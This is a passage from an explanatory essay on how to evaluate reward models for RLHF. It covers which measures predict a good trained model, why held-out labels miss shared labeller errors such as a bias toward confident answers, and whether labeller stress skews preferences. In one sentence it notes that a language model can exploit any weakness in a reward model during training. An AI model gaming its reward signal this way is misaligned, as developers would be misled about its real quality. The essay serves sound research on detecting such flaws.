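To answer this question, a developer could train one model on all the labels, a second without the labels from the labellers who most often contradict themselves on repeated pairs, and a third with the same number of labels removed at random. People who produced none of the labels would then compare the three models. The third model is necessary because results can improve by chance, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, where Mistral's win rate rose from 64.3% to 68.8% with a random 60% of the data.

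### Which measures predict a good trained model

Testing every reward model by training a language model with it is expensive, so developers want a cheaper measure that predicts the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, looked for one using a set of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Some of the tests use 16,038 preference labels from 6,120 Arena users, and others use questions with verifiable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

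One experiment used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy was trained to prefer the top-scoring response to a lower-scoring one. Arena users then compared the copies with one another and with some unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

The best predictor of a copy's success was its reward model's accuracy on individual Arena labels. Each reward model also ranked 20 other language models, but how closely its ranking matched Arena's had almost no relationship with the copy's success. A reward model can rank language models correctly by averaging over thousands of pairs while misjudging many individual responses, and training depends on its judgments of individual responses. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted success better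 than its average accuracy, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weakness during training.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of .77 between their measures and the final results. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .2 to .95. They also compared many measures, so the best one likely looks better than it is.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, found that a reward model's ability to pick the best of several responses predicted results better than its accuracy with pairs. This is unsurprising, because they didn't train any language models with the reward models. Instead, they had each reward model choose the best of several responses to benchmark questions, which uses the same skill. Frick and colleagues also tried measures of this kind and found them less useful, which they thought might be due to their training method. Developers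 should probably choose the test that most resembles how they will use the reward model.

The two studies also used different sources of labels. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, which agreed with people on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Frick and colleagues used Arena for both the test labels and the final votes. Their result therefore shows that a reward model that predicts Arena users' choices can train a model that Arena users like. If those users overlook confident errors, both the test and the final vote will favour answers that contain them.

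### Why held-out labels miss shared errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, all 120 labelling errors favoured the more confident response. A reward model trained on labels like these would always score the more confident response higher. On 1,000 new pairs from the same labellers, it would match the labels on all 800 pairs where the more confident response is better and on 120 of the other 200, or 92% in total. A perfect judge would match only 88%, because it would disagree with the 120 wrong labels. A developer who compared the two on held-out labels would choose the reward model, even though it is right on only 80% of the pairs.

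Comparing the reward model's accuracy with the ceiling set by labellers' disagreement wouldn't reveal the problem either. The best possible predictor of these labels also scores 92%, so the reward model has reached the ceiling by copying the error.

In the programming task used by Wen and colleagues, for example, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (.59) than with whether it was correct (.49). A reward model that learned the evaluators' shortcut of relying on those two tests would therefore predict their verdicts better than one that could tell which programs worked.

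Tests with verifiable answers can expose this kind of error. Frick and colleagues gave reward models pairs that contained one correct and one incorrect response. A baseline that judged responses by their length chose the correct one 46% of the time overall and 31% in coding. The best reward model averaged 69%. These tests measure whether a reward model can identify correct answers, but not how well it judges tone or values.

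Developers can also test whether changing the input changes the reward model's scores. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on a fixed test set can hide weaknesses that appear when users make typos or responses are formatted differently. They introduce such changes and measure how much less confident the reward model becomes in the response people preferred. A drop in confidence can reveal a problem even if the model still chooses the same response.

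A developer could adapt this to test for a bias towards confidence by rewording a response to sound more certain without changing its claims. If the score rises, the reward model is rewarding the tone. This works for questions with no checkable answer, but again someone has to decide whether the tone should matter.

### Whether stress changes the labels

The biases discussed so far come from features of the response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labellers' working conditions could also push labels in one direction. Some labellers may also review distressing material. If the strain makes them prefer responses that offer immediate emotional comfort, a reward model could learn that preference.

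Strain would matter less if it shifted people's choices in opposite directions. Suppose labellers who are not under strain choose the more comforting response half the time. If strain raises this to 70% for some people and lowers it to 30% for as many others, the average stays at 50%, and the changes act like random error. If strain raises it to 70% for everyone, and half the labels come from people under strain, the average rises to 60%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring the average back to 50%, even if each labeller works alone.

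This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five testable predictions and a pilot study, but do not report observing this effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from people who compare responses. It is unclear how often the same workers do both jobs.

Their proposed audit would check the writing of publicly available models for signs of the effect, using features such as how early a response offers emotional validation. They have not yet shown that these features can be measured reliably. Even if they can be, a model might write this way because its developer asked for warmth, and they make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

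A company with its own labellers could test the idea more directly, without needing to know which response in any pair was better. One group would judge some pairs both before and after a block of distressing work, and a comparison group would judge the same pairs before and after neutral work. If strain only made people less consistent, about as many choices would change towards the comforting response as away from it. If 65 out of 100 changes were towards the comforting response, and the comparison group's changes were evenly split, that would be good evidence that strain shifts choices in that direction.
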